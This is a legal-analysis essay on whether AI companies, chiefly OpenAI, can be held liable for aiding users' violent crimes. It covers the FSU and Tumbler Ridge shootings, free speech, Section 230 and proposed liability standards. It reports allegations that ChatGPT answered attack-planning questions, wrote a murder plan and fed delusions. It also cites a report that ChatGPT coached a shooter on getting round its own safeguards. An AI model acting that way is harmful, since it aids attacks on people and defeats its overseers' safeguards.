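Accounts of the same exchange can differ greatly. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised Ikner on the place and time that would allow the most potential victims. The factual part of Mall's complaint says that he asked when the union was busiest and ChatGPT told him the usual hours, but her claim for aiding and abetting describes this as advice on when a shooting would have "the maximum effect". If Ikner asked only about busy times, the answer would have been just as useful to a student hoping to avoid a lunch queue. If he had already connected the question to an attack, answering it would be more like telling the warehouse thief when nobody is watching the loading bay. A court will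 need to see the messages in sequence to determine which happened.

### How close this comes to a decomposed request

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), she argues that the company "should have realized the combination of Ikner's inputs" would lead to mass casualties. Mall complains that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots". Both argue that OpenAI should have treated scattered questions as a single request for help with an attack.

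Ikner's conversations are an imperfect example of a decomposed request, because Mall does not allege that he split up his questions to avoid a refusal, and some of them were worrying by themselves. But the problem of knowledge is the same whether or not a user spreads the evidence across questions deliberately.

Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the questions should have raised alarms. Most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, many people are curious about attempts to assassinate a president, and a student afraid of school shootings might well wonder what would happen after one at FSU.

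Each of these explanations is reasonable for a single question, but far fewer harmless users would ask about all of these subjects and also upload photographs of guns. The questions are not independent evidence, however. An anxious student who asks about one school shooting will probably ask about others, and a new gun owner will have several questions about his gun. Mall's lawyers also selected these exchanges after the attack from months of ordinary conversation. It is hard to judge how strongly Ikner's questions pointed to a shooting without knowing how many harmless users ask a similar mix.

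Mall has a better argument about ChatGPT's memory. She alleges that since about 2024 the chatbot has been able to use a user's past conversations to personalise its answers, and that this feature is on by default. OpenAI was therefore already connecting users' conversations for their convenience, and one of the safeguards that Mall calls feasible would connect them to detect danger. She also quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, and that it was researching how to make them work across several conversations.

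This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have put the questions together. But it is evidence of what the company could have built, not of what any employee knew, so it helps a claim for negligence or defective design much more than a claim for aiding and abetting.

Human reviewers might also have reached a flagged conversation too late. By Mall's account, Ikner asked some of his most alarming questions on the day of the attack, which he began about an hour after reaching a campus car park at about eleven. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to act on his earlier questions, which were weaker evidence of a plan.

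### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors had initially reviewed Ikner's chat logs. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the state's law on principals, under which someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as responsible as the person who commits it. The law requires that the crime was at least attempted, as it clearly was here.

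The announcement does not mention the helper's state of mind, which is likely to be the main obstacle. Florida judges ordinarily instruct juries that a helper must have consciously intended that the crime be done. This is close to Learned Hand's rule, so even an employee who knew about the plan but was indifferent to it might not be guilty.

Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". A person who had answered all of Ikner's questions would at least have heard them all, and a jury could have considered what that person understood and wanted. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors must show that someone at OpenAI had the necessary intent.

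Their subpoena suggests that they are looking for one. They asked for organisation charts from three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of the employees working on ChatGPT. They also asked for policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. These documents could show who was responsible for handling dangerous conversations, and perhaps that managers knew some users were dangerous, but they are unlikely to show that anybody knew about Ikner.

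Prosecutors could avoid having to prove intent by charging OpenAI with a crime based on its own recklessness, as Indiana did with Ford. So far they do not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees.

Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In September, Uthmeier sought to stop the company from developing its models, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). That remedy would affect many people who have never asked ChatGPT anything dangerous.

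Uthmeier also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products abet crimes, as WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports. He may not be fully confident that the present law is enough.

### Mall's claim for aiding and abetting

Six of Mall's seven claims are for negligence or a defective product. The seventh is for aiding and abetting Ikner's shooting of her. She alleges that OpenAI had actual knowledge of his plan, or was wilfully blind to it, and gave him substantial assistance.

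Mall alleges that OpenAI knew about the plan "through the direct content of Ikner's chat logs", but courts in the banking cases did not treat a company as knowing everything in its unread records. Mall also alleges that ChatGPT failed to pass the conversations to human reviewers. If so, it is hard to see which employee knew. A plaintiff may make inconsistent claims at this stage, but she will eventually need evidence that someone read the messages and understood them.

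The allegation of wilful blindness has a similar weakness. Under *Global-Tech*, wilful blindness requires that someone at OpenAI believed Ikner was probably planning an attack and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Mall alleges instead that the company cut back safety testing, rushed out its models and failed to build adequate monitoring. If true, this might be seriously careless, but it is not a decision to avoid learning about Ikner.

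Mall's case on assistance is stronger. She points to answers ChatGPT gave Ikner himself about operating the guns, ammunition, media coverage and busy times. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack. Mall also counts OpenAI's failure to tell the authorities as assistance, but under *Taamneh* inaction is a much weaker basis for liability.

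She probably goes too far in alleging that, without ChatGPT, Ikner would have been "wholly incapable" of identifying his guns, learning to use them and choosing ammunition. He already had the guns, and people can learn about guns from manuals, websites and shops. By her own account, the shotgun he first tried to use did not fire. She does not really need this allegation, because help can be substantial even if the wrongdoer could have managed without it.

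OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the FSU suits. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. To defeat an aiding and abetting claim, OpenAI needs to show only that it did not know. Whether it could have known matters more for negligence, and the memory feature makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have.

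Mall answers the argument about duty by claiming that OpenAI voluntarily undertook to monitor conversations and refer some of them to the police, and therefore had to do so carefully. Courts sometimes hold people responsible for carelessly performing a service they were free not to offer, but the plaintiff must usually show that the careless service increased the danger or that someone relied on it. Mall alleges increased danger, but imperfect monitoring seems no worse for her than none. If her argument succeeded, companies would also have a reason to monitor less.

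Her claim for negligent entrustment avoids this problem. She argues that OpenAI controlled access to ChatGPT and should have known from Ikner's conversations that he was dangerous. The claim resembles one against someone who lends a car to a driver he should know is drunk. The comparison is imperfect because a drunk driver may be recognisable at a glance, while Ikner's messages were spread over months.

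At least one other survivor, Reese Gourley, has sued. In *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, Sutton (2026) reports that the suit names OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

### The account that OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

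OpenAI has confirmed some of the earlier history. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), its misuse-detection systems flagged the suspect's account in June 2025. The company banned her but did not refer her to the police. She later evaded the ban with a second account.

In suits filed in California in April, the families also claim that the system flagged her for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that a safety team then reviewed the conversations and urged managers to tell the authorities, but that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account. Altman had apologised the week before the suits. His apology may matter morally, but it does not establish what anyone at the company knew in June 2025.

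Teachers, students and a principal filed thirty more suits in September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. The suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendations to alert the police, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims.

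Mall's Florida complaint also alleges that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases of users talking about extreme violence or mass shootings, including Van Rootselaar's, and that senior leaders decided not to report most of them. That discussion cannot prove what OpenAI knew about Ikner, because it took place after the FSU shooting. It could be important for Tumbler Ridge, because ten conversations are few enough for a company to review individually and report to the police.

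OpenAI might still have had an honest reason not to call. Its published policy, which Mall quotes, allows a referral when reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Van Rootselaar's attack was eight months away, and the reviewers may have seen no date or target. The plaintiffs will want to know why members of the safety team recommended a call if her messages did not meet that standard.

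### Knowledge, assistance and intent in Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. To prove aiding and abetting, they must show that OpenAI knew about the wrong while it was giving the help. The order of events makes this difficult, although their case initially seems much stronger than Mall's because employees had read the conversations.

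ChatGPT may have helped Van Rootselaar before the June review, but apparently no employee knew about her then. Employees knew about her after the review, but the company had closed her account, so any later help presumably came through her second account. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that someone at OpenAI connected that account to the banned user, or perhaps that the company deliberately avoided finding out. Futurism quotes their allegation that OpenAI invited her back after deactivating the first account. If an employee did so knowing who she was, that would largely supply the evidence they need. An automatic message to banned users would be much weaker evidence.

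They must also establish what the reviewers knew, since California's test in *Casey* requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong. An earlier suit in British Columbia, since replaced by the California litigation, alleged specific knowledge that she was using ChatGPT to plan "a mass casualty event like the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting", according to Fortune (2026). The word "like" may matter, because a reviewer could know that she was planning a shooting without knowing which school she would attack, and that may not be specific enough. A reviewer might also have been unable to tell a plan from a violent fantasy. A recommendation to call the police does not prove that anyone was certain, because people often call the police when they are only worried.

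The plaintiffs rely on ChatGPT's design to show assistance. The earlier suit described it as a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally", and the April suits allege that the model GPT-4o played a crucial role. According to Claims Journal (2026), Jay Edelson, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told reporters that this was not like typing a question about buying a gun into Google. The distinction is fair, but under the reasoning in *Taamneh*, a design that treats every user the same way does not show a decision to help this one, so the plaintiffs will have to show what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar.

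For months the public knew almost nothing about that. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked OpenAI for the chat records, and the company refused. It has lost an attempt to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The ruling, the most recent reported in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, concerns evidence and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

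Global News also describes a September report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards and obtain information about violent scenarios. If the logs confirm this, it would be hard to call the help ordinary. It would resemble the drug company's advice about order forms in *Direct Sales*, except that employees gave that advice. ChatGPT's advice would show that its safeguards had failed, but the plaintiffs would still need evidence of what a person knew or intended.

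Specific intent is the weakest part of the claim. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of "choosing profit over the lives of the children of Tumbler Ridge", but putting profit first doesn't mean wanting a shooting. The allegation that executives were protecting the company's image also suggests that they didn't want one, since a massacre by a user would badly damage that image. Closing the account, even if it was an inadequate response, is further evidence that OpenAI didn't want to help the attacker. If a court followed Hand's formula, as Thomas did in *Taamneh*, the claim would probably fail on this point. If it applied *Casey*, the plaintiffs could succeed without proving that OpenAI wanted the attack, but they would still have to prove that it knew about the plan when it helped.

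| | Florida State | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who had read the conversations before the attack | None, on the public evidence | Reviewers, in June 2025 |
| OpenAI's response before the attack | No known restriction of the account | Closed the account but did not tell the police |
| Main gap in proving knowledge | No employee is known to have recognised a plan | Employees may not have known of a specific attack, or of the second account |
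| Public evidence of ChatGPT's answers | Long quotations in Mall's complaint | Little, apart from press reports |
| More promising claim | Defective design or careless monitoring | Careless failure to warn |

### Where to hold the trial, and whether OpenAI had to warn anyone

British Columbia brought its own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province, too, alleges that OpenAI's leaders refused a recommendation to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Its lawyers wrote, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." If the province wins, it plans to spend the money on support for Tumbler Ridge, including a new school.

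This suit focuses on the failure to warn. It therefore avoids most of the difficulty about the second account, because OpenAI could have called the police in June 2025 whether or not Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT again. The province also does not need to show that anyone wanted the shooting, but it must persuade the court that OpenAI had a duty to call.

American law doesn't usually require people to warn others about a third person's crimes, but there are exceptions for certain relationships. The best known comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case, which requires psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. The plaintiffs could argue that a chatbot in which people confide is comparable. OpenAI could reply that it has no professional training in judging patients and has vastly more users than any therapist has patients. That reply is weaker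 once its own specialists have read a conversation and recommended a call.

The province must also prove that a call would have made a difference, which is harder than showing that it could have. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have visited Van Rootselaar, found no grounds for an arrest and left.

OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia and has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' suits in California (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argues that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, which local judges and jurors are best placed to assess. OpenAI also argues that many witnesses are in British Columbia and that a California court cannot compel them to testify (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting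 lawsuits belong in Canada*).

Sharma answers that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report. Both sides have a point, because they emphasise different parts of the case. The people who can explain what OpenAI knew and why it did not call the police presumably work mostly in California, while those who can explain what the police would have done are in British Columbia. A claim for aiding and abetting depends mainly on the people at OpenAI, so it fits California rather better than the negligence claim does.

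The choice of court could affect the result as well as the convenience of witnesses. A Canadian court might not apply *Casey* or the Restatement, and a California court might still apply British Columbia law to some questions. There is no reported decision yet on OpenAI's motions.

### Other suits, and what courts have decided

Plaintiffs have also blamed ChatGPT for violence within families. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports an allegation that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and escape punishment. If that is true, her request, unlike a decomposed one, almost certainly revealed its purpose. The plaintiff could then prove much more easily that the help was not ordinary. But a conventional aiding and abetting claim would still require that someone at OpenAI knew about the help.

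Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case on behalf of Soelberg's estate, finding that a separate state-court case on behalf of Adams's estate was not reason enough to do so. He did not decide whether OpenAI had helped to cause the deaths.

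No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot provider aided and abetted a user's attack on someone else. There is also no reported ruling on the merits of the FSU suits, in which OpenAI may also raise free speech and platform immunity as defenses.

The closest decision comes from a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her teenage son died by suicide. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) cites a May 2025 order in which a federal court in Florida granted part of Character Technologies' motion to dismiss and denied the rest. The court appears to have let an aiding and abetting claim against Google proceed.

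But the principal in that claim was Character Technologies, and Google was the alleged helper. Two companies that work closely together can learn a great deal about each other's products, so the plaintiff has a realistic way to prove knowledge. Mall, however, has to prove that OpenAI knew what one student was planning. The ruling also came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so it did not establish that Google had done anything wrong.

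## Free speech and platform immunity as limits

If the Florida State plaintiffs found an email showing that an OpenAI employee knew about the attack beforehand and let ChatGPT keep answering, they would have good evidence of knowledge and assistance, but they could still lose. OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's answers as speech, and that Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from this kind of claim. The free speech argument has already come up in one of the Florida State suits, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

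### Advocacy and instructions

Ohio convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence after he gave a threatening speech at a rally. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Urging an angry crowd outside a warehouse to break in immediately could meet this test, but writing a pamphlet that defends theft from large companies could not, even if a reader later steals from one.

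Applying the same test to instructions would protect nearly all of them, because people who learn how to commit a crime seldom commit it at once. But a list of the guards' shifts adds nothing to a debate about property, and it helps a thief whatever he believes. Courts have therefore treated instructions as possible assistance.

The same speaker can criticise a law and help people break it. *United States v. Freeman* (1985) concerned seminars for tax protesters. Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, held that the jury had to consider free speech on the charges where the defendant had mainly complained that the tax laws were unfair, but not on those where he had directly helped people prepare false returns. In *Mendelsohn* (1990), the same appeals court refused free speech protection to defendants who had distributed a computer program for recording and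 analysing illegal bets.

### The murder manual

The leading case on instructions, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, arose from three murders in Maryland in March 1993. James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million held in trust for Trevor, who was paralysed. Perry owned a copy of *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, published by Paladin Enterprises. Judge Michael Luttig (1997) listed more than a dozen ways in which Perry had followed the book, from how he found his client to how he disposed of the gun.

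The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. So that the court could rule on free speech alone, Paladin conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use it to plan murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin anyway, partly because the book did not incite anyone to imminent violence.

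Luttig's court reversed that decision. He pointed out that people commit blackmail, perjury and forgery with words, and that the First Amendment does not prevent the government from punishing those crimes. He saw no reason to treat assisting a crime with words differently, at least when the helper's purpose is to assist the crime and the help goes beyond abstract advocacy. He wrote that *Hit Man* was so detailed it was as if the instructor were "literally present" with the killer.

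Luttig also suggested that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. Otherwise, people who publish to large, mixed audiences might withhold useful material for fear of lawsuits. He did not have to decide this because Paladin had conceded its purpose. He added that a jury could have inferred that purpose without the concession, because the book called itself "an instruction book on murder". Few AI companies will describe their products in a way that gives such direct evidence of purpose.

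The case never reached a jury. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, the Supreme Court declined to hear it, Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book. Henderson and colleagues note that critics have attacked the court's reasoning and that most courts have refused to impose liability in less extreme cases. *Rice* is good authority that a publisher's words can count as assistance, but because of Paladin's concessions it gives little guidance about a publisher who only knows that some readers are criminals.

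### One known listener or a general audience

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that the publisher Paladin wanted its readers to kill people. He thinks it mainly wanted to sell books to armchair warriors and would have preferred that nobody act on them, if only to avoid legal trouble. He therefore finds the speaker's purpose an unhelpful test and pays more attention to the audience.

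Volokh imagines a retired burglar whose friend asks how to disable an alarm for a planned burglary. The burglar tells him to give up the plan and wants no share of the proceeds, but explains anyway out of friendship. His purpose is not to promote the burglary. Volokh would still deny the advice constitutional protection because the burglar gives it only to someone he knows will probably use it for a crime, so punishing him would not deprive any honest person of information.

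Someone who writes a chemistry textbook that discusses explosives is in a different position. He can be practically certain that a few readers will misuse the book, but he cannot write a version that only honest people can read. Volokh compares this to selling alcohol. A shop breaks the law if it sells to a customer it knows is a minor, but a manufacturer may supply a college town even though it is quite certain that some of the alcohol will reach minors.

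Volokh also thinks public debate needs details. Someone arguing that the police could not reliably trace guns by their ballistic markings will persuade few people unless he can explain how easily owners can change the markings. A purpose test would not protect him very well, because jurors would have to guess at his motives and might assume the worst if they disliked his politics. Volokh suspects this happened to the socialist Eugene Debs, whom a jury convicted over a speech against the draft during the First World War.

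For speech to a general audience, Volokh would allow only two exceptions, and he is less confident about them. One is for facts with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's computer passwords. The other is for information that could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a biological attack. Instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen could fall within this exception even if most of their readers were students.

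Congress made a similar distinction for bomb-making information. Under 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), someone who distributes it to the public is guilty only if he intends it to be used for a crime. If he gives it to a particular person, he need only know that the person intends to use it for a crime.

### Which of these a chatbot's answer resembles

Like the retired burglar's advice, a chatbot's answer is given to one person. But the burglar knew what his friend was planning. If no employee has read the warehouse thief's conversation, the company knows that some of its users are thieves but not that he is one, so its position is closer to the textbook author's.

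The company's audience also includes honest people who ask the same four questions as the thief. A rule that makes the chatbot refuse the thief's fourth question will make it refuse theirs too. A court that considered only the thief's private conversation would overlook the answers these people would lose.

The comparison with a textbook fails once an employee recognises a user's plan to steal, because the company can then stop helping that user without refusing anyone else. On Volokh's analysis, the First Amendment would not protect the company if it kept helping, even if nobody at the company wanted the theft to happen.

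A tailored answer is harder to classify if no employee knows about it. The chatbot's advice about when to arrive at the loading bay has little value to honest people, so the case for protecting it is weak. A plaintiff suing for aiding and abetting would still have to prove knowledge, however. A publisher of model weights never sees a conversation, so the textbook is the better comparison for it in every case.

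### Whether a model's output is speech

These comparisons assume that a chatbot's output is speech. The best-known ruling on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

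Courthouse News quotes Judge Anne Conway's complaint that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind these chatbots, was speech. She did not rule that chatbots have no constitutional protection. The Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", which would make little sense if she had decided that the output was not speech.

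In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) says that words strung together are obviously speech and that the real question is whose speech they are. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that chatbot output can reflect the choices of the people who create and use the software. It warns that, without protection, chatbots could be banned by the government for criticising it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that treating output as speech is better than letting the government decide which answers AI may give. By contrast, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that the chatbot's output was not protected speech and that the court needed a factual record before deciding.

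EFF's warning is persuasive. It is hard to believe that the government could forbid criticism of a president just because software wrote it. But recognising output as speech would not make AI companies immune, since the publisher of *Hit Man* was not immune even though the book was speech. It would matter most in negligence claims, where a company might have to pay for an answer that nobody at the company intended or knew about.

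Plaintiffs can try to avoid the problem by suing over a product's design. Conway allowed Garcia's product liability claims where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. In her FSU suit, for example, Elizabeth Mall says OpenAI should have connected a user's conversations to detect danger. That seems to be a complaint about design, but one reason to connect the conversations is to change how ChatGPT answers.

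Conway let the aiding and abetting claim against Google proceed. According to Goldman, she distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' specific needs. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that she later refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties then settled, so the case ended without a final ruling on whether the output was speech.

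### Whose words they are under Section 230

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. If a thief posts a guide to warehouse alarms on a forum, the forum's owner is generally immune from a lawsuit over it. The owner would have no immunity if it had written the guide or been partly responsible for creating or developing it.

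Many services do something in between. Henderson and colleagues describe decisions that protected search engines when they displayed short extracts from other people's pages. But in *Roommates.com* (2008), a housing website lost its immunity to the extent that it had structured its questions to users in legally problematic ways. Courts often consider whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

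The argument against immunity for chatbots is that they compose new text rather than just passing on someone else's. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, saying that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Two of the politicians who drafted Section 230 agree. Jess Miers has argued that the immunity should cover generative AI because its output derives from other people's writing.

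Henderson and colleagues think the result will depend on how a particular system produces its answers.

| How the system answers | Source of the words | Chance of immunity, according to Henderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes passages from other people's pages | Other people | Fairly good, unless the selection changes the meaning |
| Finds pages, then paraphrases and combines them | Partly other people, partly the model | Uncertain |
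| Composes text from patterns learned in training | Mostly the model | Poor in many cases |
| Composes text after the company's contractors have written examples for it | The model, with more direct influence from the company | Less clear, because the company looks more like an author |

One example of a misleading selection is a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things not to do. Every word came from the website, but the system had reversed the meaning.

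If the chatbot answered the thief's question about alarms by quoting a manufacturer's website, the company would have a good claim to immunity for that answer. Its claim would be much weaker for the advice about the loading bay, because no website contained that plan and the chatbot's contribution made the answer useful for a theft.

The last row of the table points to an awkward incentive. Paying contractors to write careful examples can make a model safer, but it also makes the company look more like the author of the model's answers. Relying on user ratings instead might preserve more immunity, though users can manipulate a model into behaving badly. The incentive would largely disappear if courts held that Section 230 does not cover generated text, however the model was trained.

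Immunity could also protect the company that is more likely to be liable under a knowledge standard. Henderson and colleagues think that a company hosting someone else's model is likely to be immune, while the model's builder may not be. But the host can see users' requests, so it is more likely than the builder to have known about a crime.

A company that calls its chatbot's answers its own expression strengthens its free speech argument but undermines its claim under Section 230 that the answers came from someone else. It can avoid this conflict by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did. Goldman thinks Character Technologies sacrificed some of its strongest free speech arguments by doing so.

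Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, so it would not protect an AI company charged with aiding a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 2(a). The exception does not cover state criminal law, so OpenAI could still raise Section 230 as a defence if Florida's investigation led to charges.

### When purpose may be the constitutional minimum

The First Amendment may also restrict which mental state a legislature or court can choose. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the defendant took nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a statute against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. Read broadly, the statute might have covered a man who only told his undocumented neighbour that he hoped she would stay. The Supreme Court upheld it by reading it to cover only the purposeful solicitation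 and facilitation of specific illegal acts.

*Hansen* supports Luttig's suggestion that knowledge may sometimes be insufficient when the assistance consists of speech, but it interpreted one statute and did not establish a purpose requirement for every case. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. That offence requires only recklessness. Her messages went to one person whose situation she knew, so the decision is consistent with Volokh's distinction between a known listener and a general audience.

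If courts treat chatbot output as speech, the minimum mental state the Constitution requires for liability may depend on what the company knows about its user. Purpose may be necessary when the company has only released a general-purpose model to the public, while knowledge is probably enough when an employee has recognised one user's plan and let the chatbot continue. A law that made the company liable for carelessly answering the thief's four questions would be more vulnerable to challenge, because it would give companies a reason to refuse job applicants and shopkeepers who ask the same questions.

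## Proposed standards and how each would decide the same case

Within those constitutional limits, a legislature could make an AI company's liability depend on almost any mental state, and lawmakers, prosecutors and scholars have suggested most of the options. These range from holding a company liable only if it wanted the crime to happen to making it pay for the harm even if it did nothing wrong. The choice changes the result of the warehouse case less often than one might expect, because even the strictest rules usually require the chatbot's answers to have made some difference.

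### Developers of neutral tools

In an August 2025 speech on digital assets, Matthew Galeotti of the US Justice Department came close to announcing a purpose rule for software developers, saying that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of those tools. Just Security's guide infers that the department is currently unlikely to charge AI companies without clear evidence of criminal intent.

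Under this approach, the company in the warehouse case is not liable even if an employee read and understood all four questions, as long as nobody at the company wanted the theft.

Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* argued that the speech changed very little. The speech's promise about accomplices gives a developer little protection if prosecutors can charge a separate offence with a lower mental requirement. About two weeks before the speech, a New York jury had convicted Roman Storm, who helped create the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, a crime that does not depend on wanting any customer to break the law.

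A purpose rule also excuses the employee who recognises the plan but does not care. Its defenders can reply, as Girgis does, that a separate, lesser offence would suit him better. This is a good answer in criminal law, but it does not justify denying the warehouse owner compensation.

### Bans on tools made for one purpose

Since it is hard to prove what a developer wanted, some legislatures have banned particular products instead. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the European Union's ban on "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material.

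The EU's ban on AI "nudification" covers more than apps made for that purpose, although Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered it through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists three prohibitions. The first is on putting a system on the market for the purpose of making such images, the second is on putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and the third applies to those who deploy a system. A company that doesn't want such images made can therefore break the law by releasing an image generator with poor safeguards, which makes the ban partly a negligence rule.

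Britain has created two criminal offences. The section headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators* criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a thing for use in creating such images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives a maximum sentence of five years. The official legislation website has listed the section as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. The other offence, in *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making or supplying nudification tools. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explain that this second offence depends on whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for nudification. The prosecutor can therefore point to the tool's features and marketing, and does not need an incriminating email.

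None of these laws covers theft. A similar ban on theft-planning software would apply to a model that someone had retrained to defeat alarms, even if the supplier never saw any requests, but not to a general-purpose chatbot.

A supplier could try to evade such a ban by calling its product a general photo editor. The British reasonable-person test should defeat the crudest attempts, and the EU's safety requirement applies whatever the supplier calls the product. But these bans work because hardly anyone has a lawful use for the output. Advice about van hire is nearly always innocent, so a legislature could not ban it or usefully require safeguards against it.

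### Knowledge of one user's plan

Under a less demanding rule, a company would be liable if someone there knew what a particular user was planning and the company kept helping him. The rule is close to section 876(b) of the Restatement and to the approach Justice Sotomayor preferred in *Cox*. Volokh's distinction between a known listener and a general audience suggests the First Amendment would allow the rule.

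A legislature could add a duty to act on notice, modeled on existing federal law. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, an online provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but need not search for it. A similar rule for planned crimes would require a company to stop helping a user, and perhaps to call the police, once a reviewer, a relative or a detective had given it good reason to believe that the user was planning a crime.

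The company would not be liable in the warehouse case if the thief only asked his four questions, because even a reviewer who read them all would think he was probably honest. If he also announced the robbery and a reviewer read the announcement, the company would have to cut him off or risk paying for the stolen goods.

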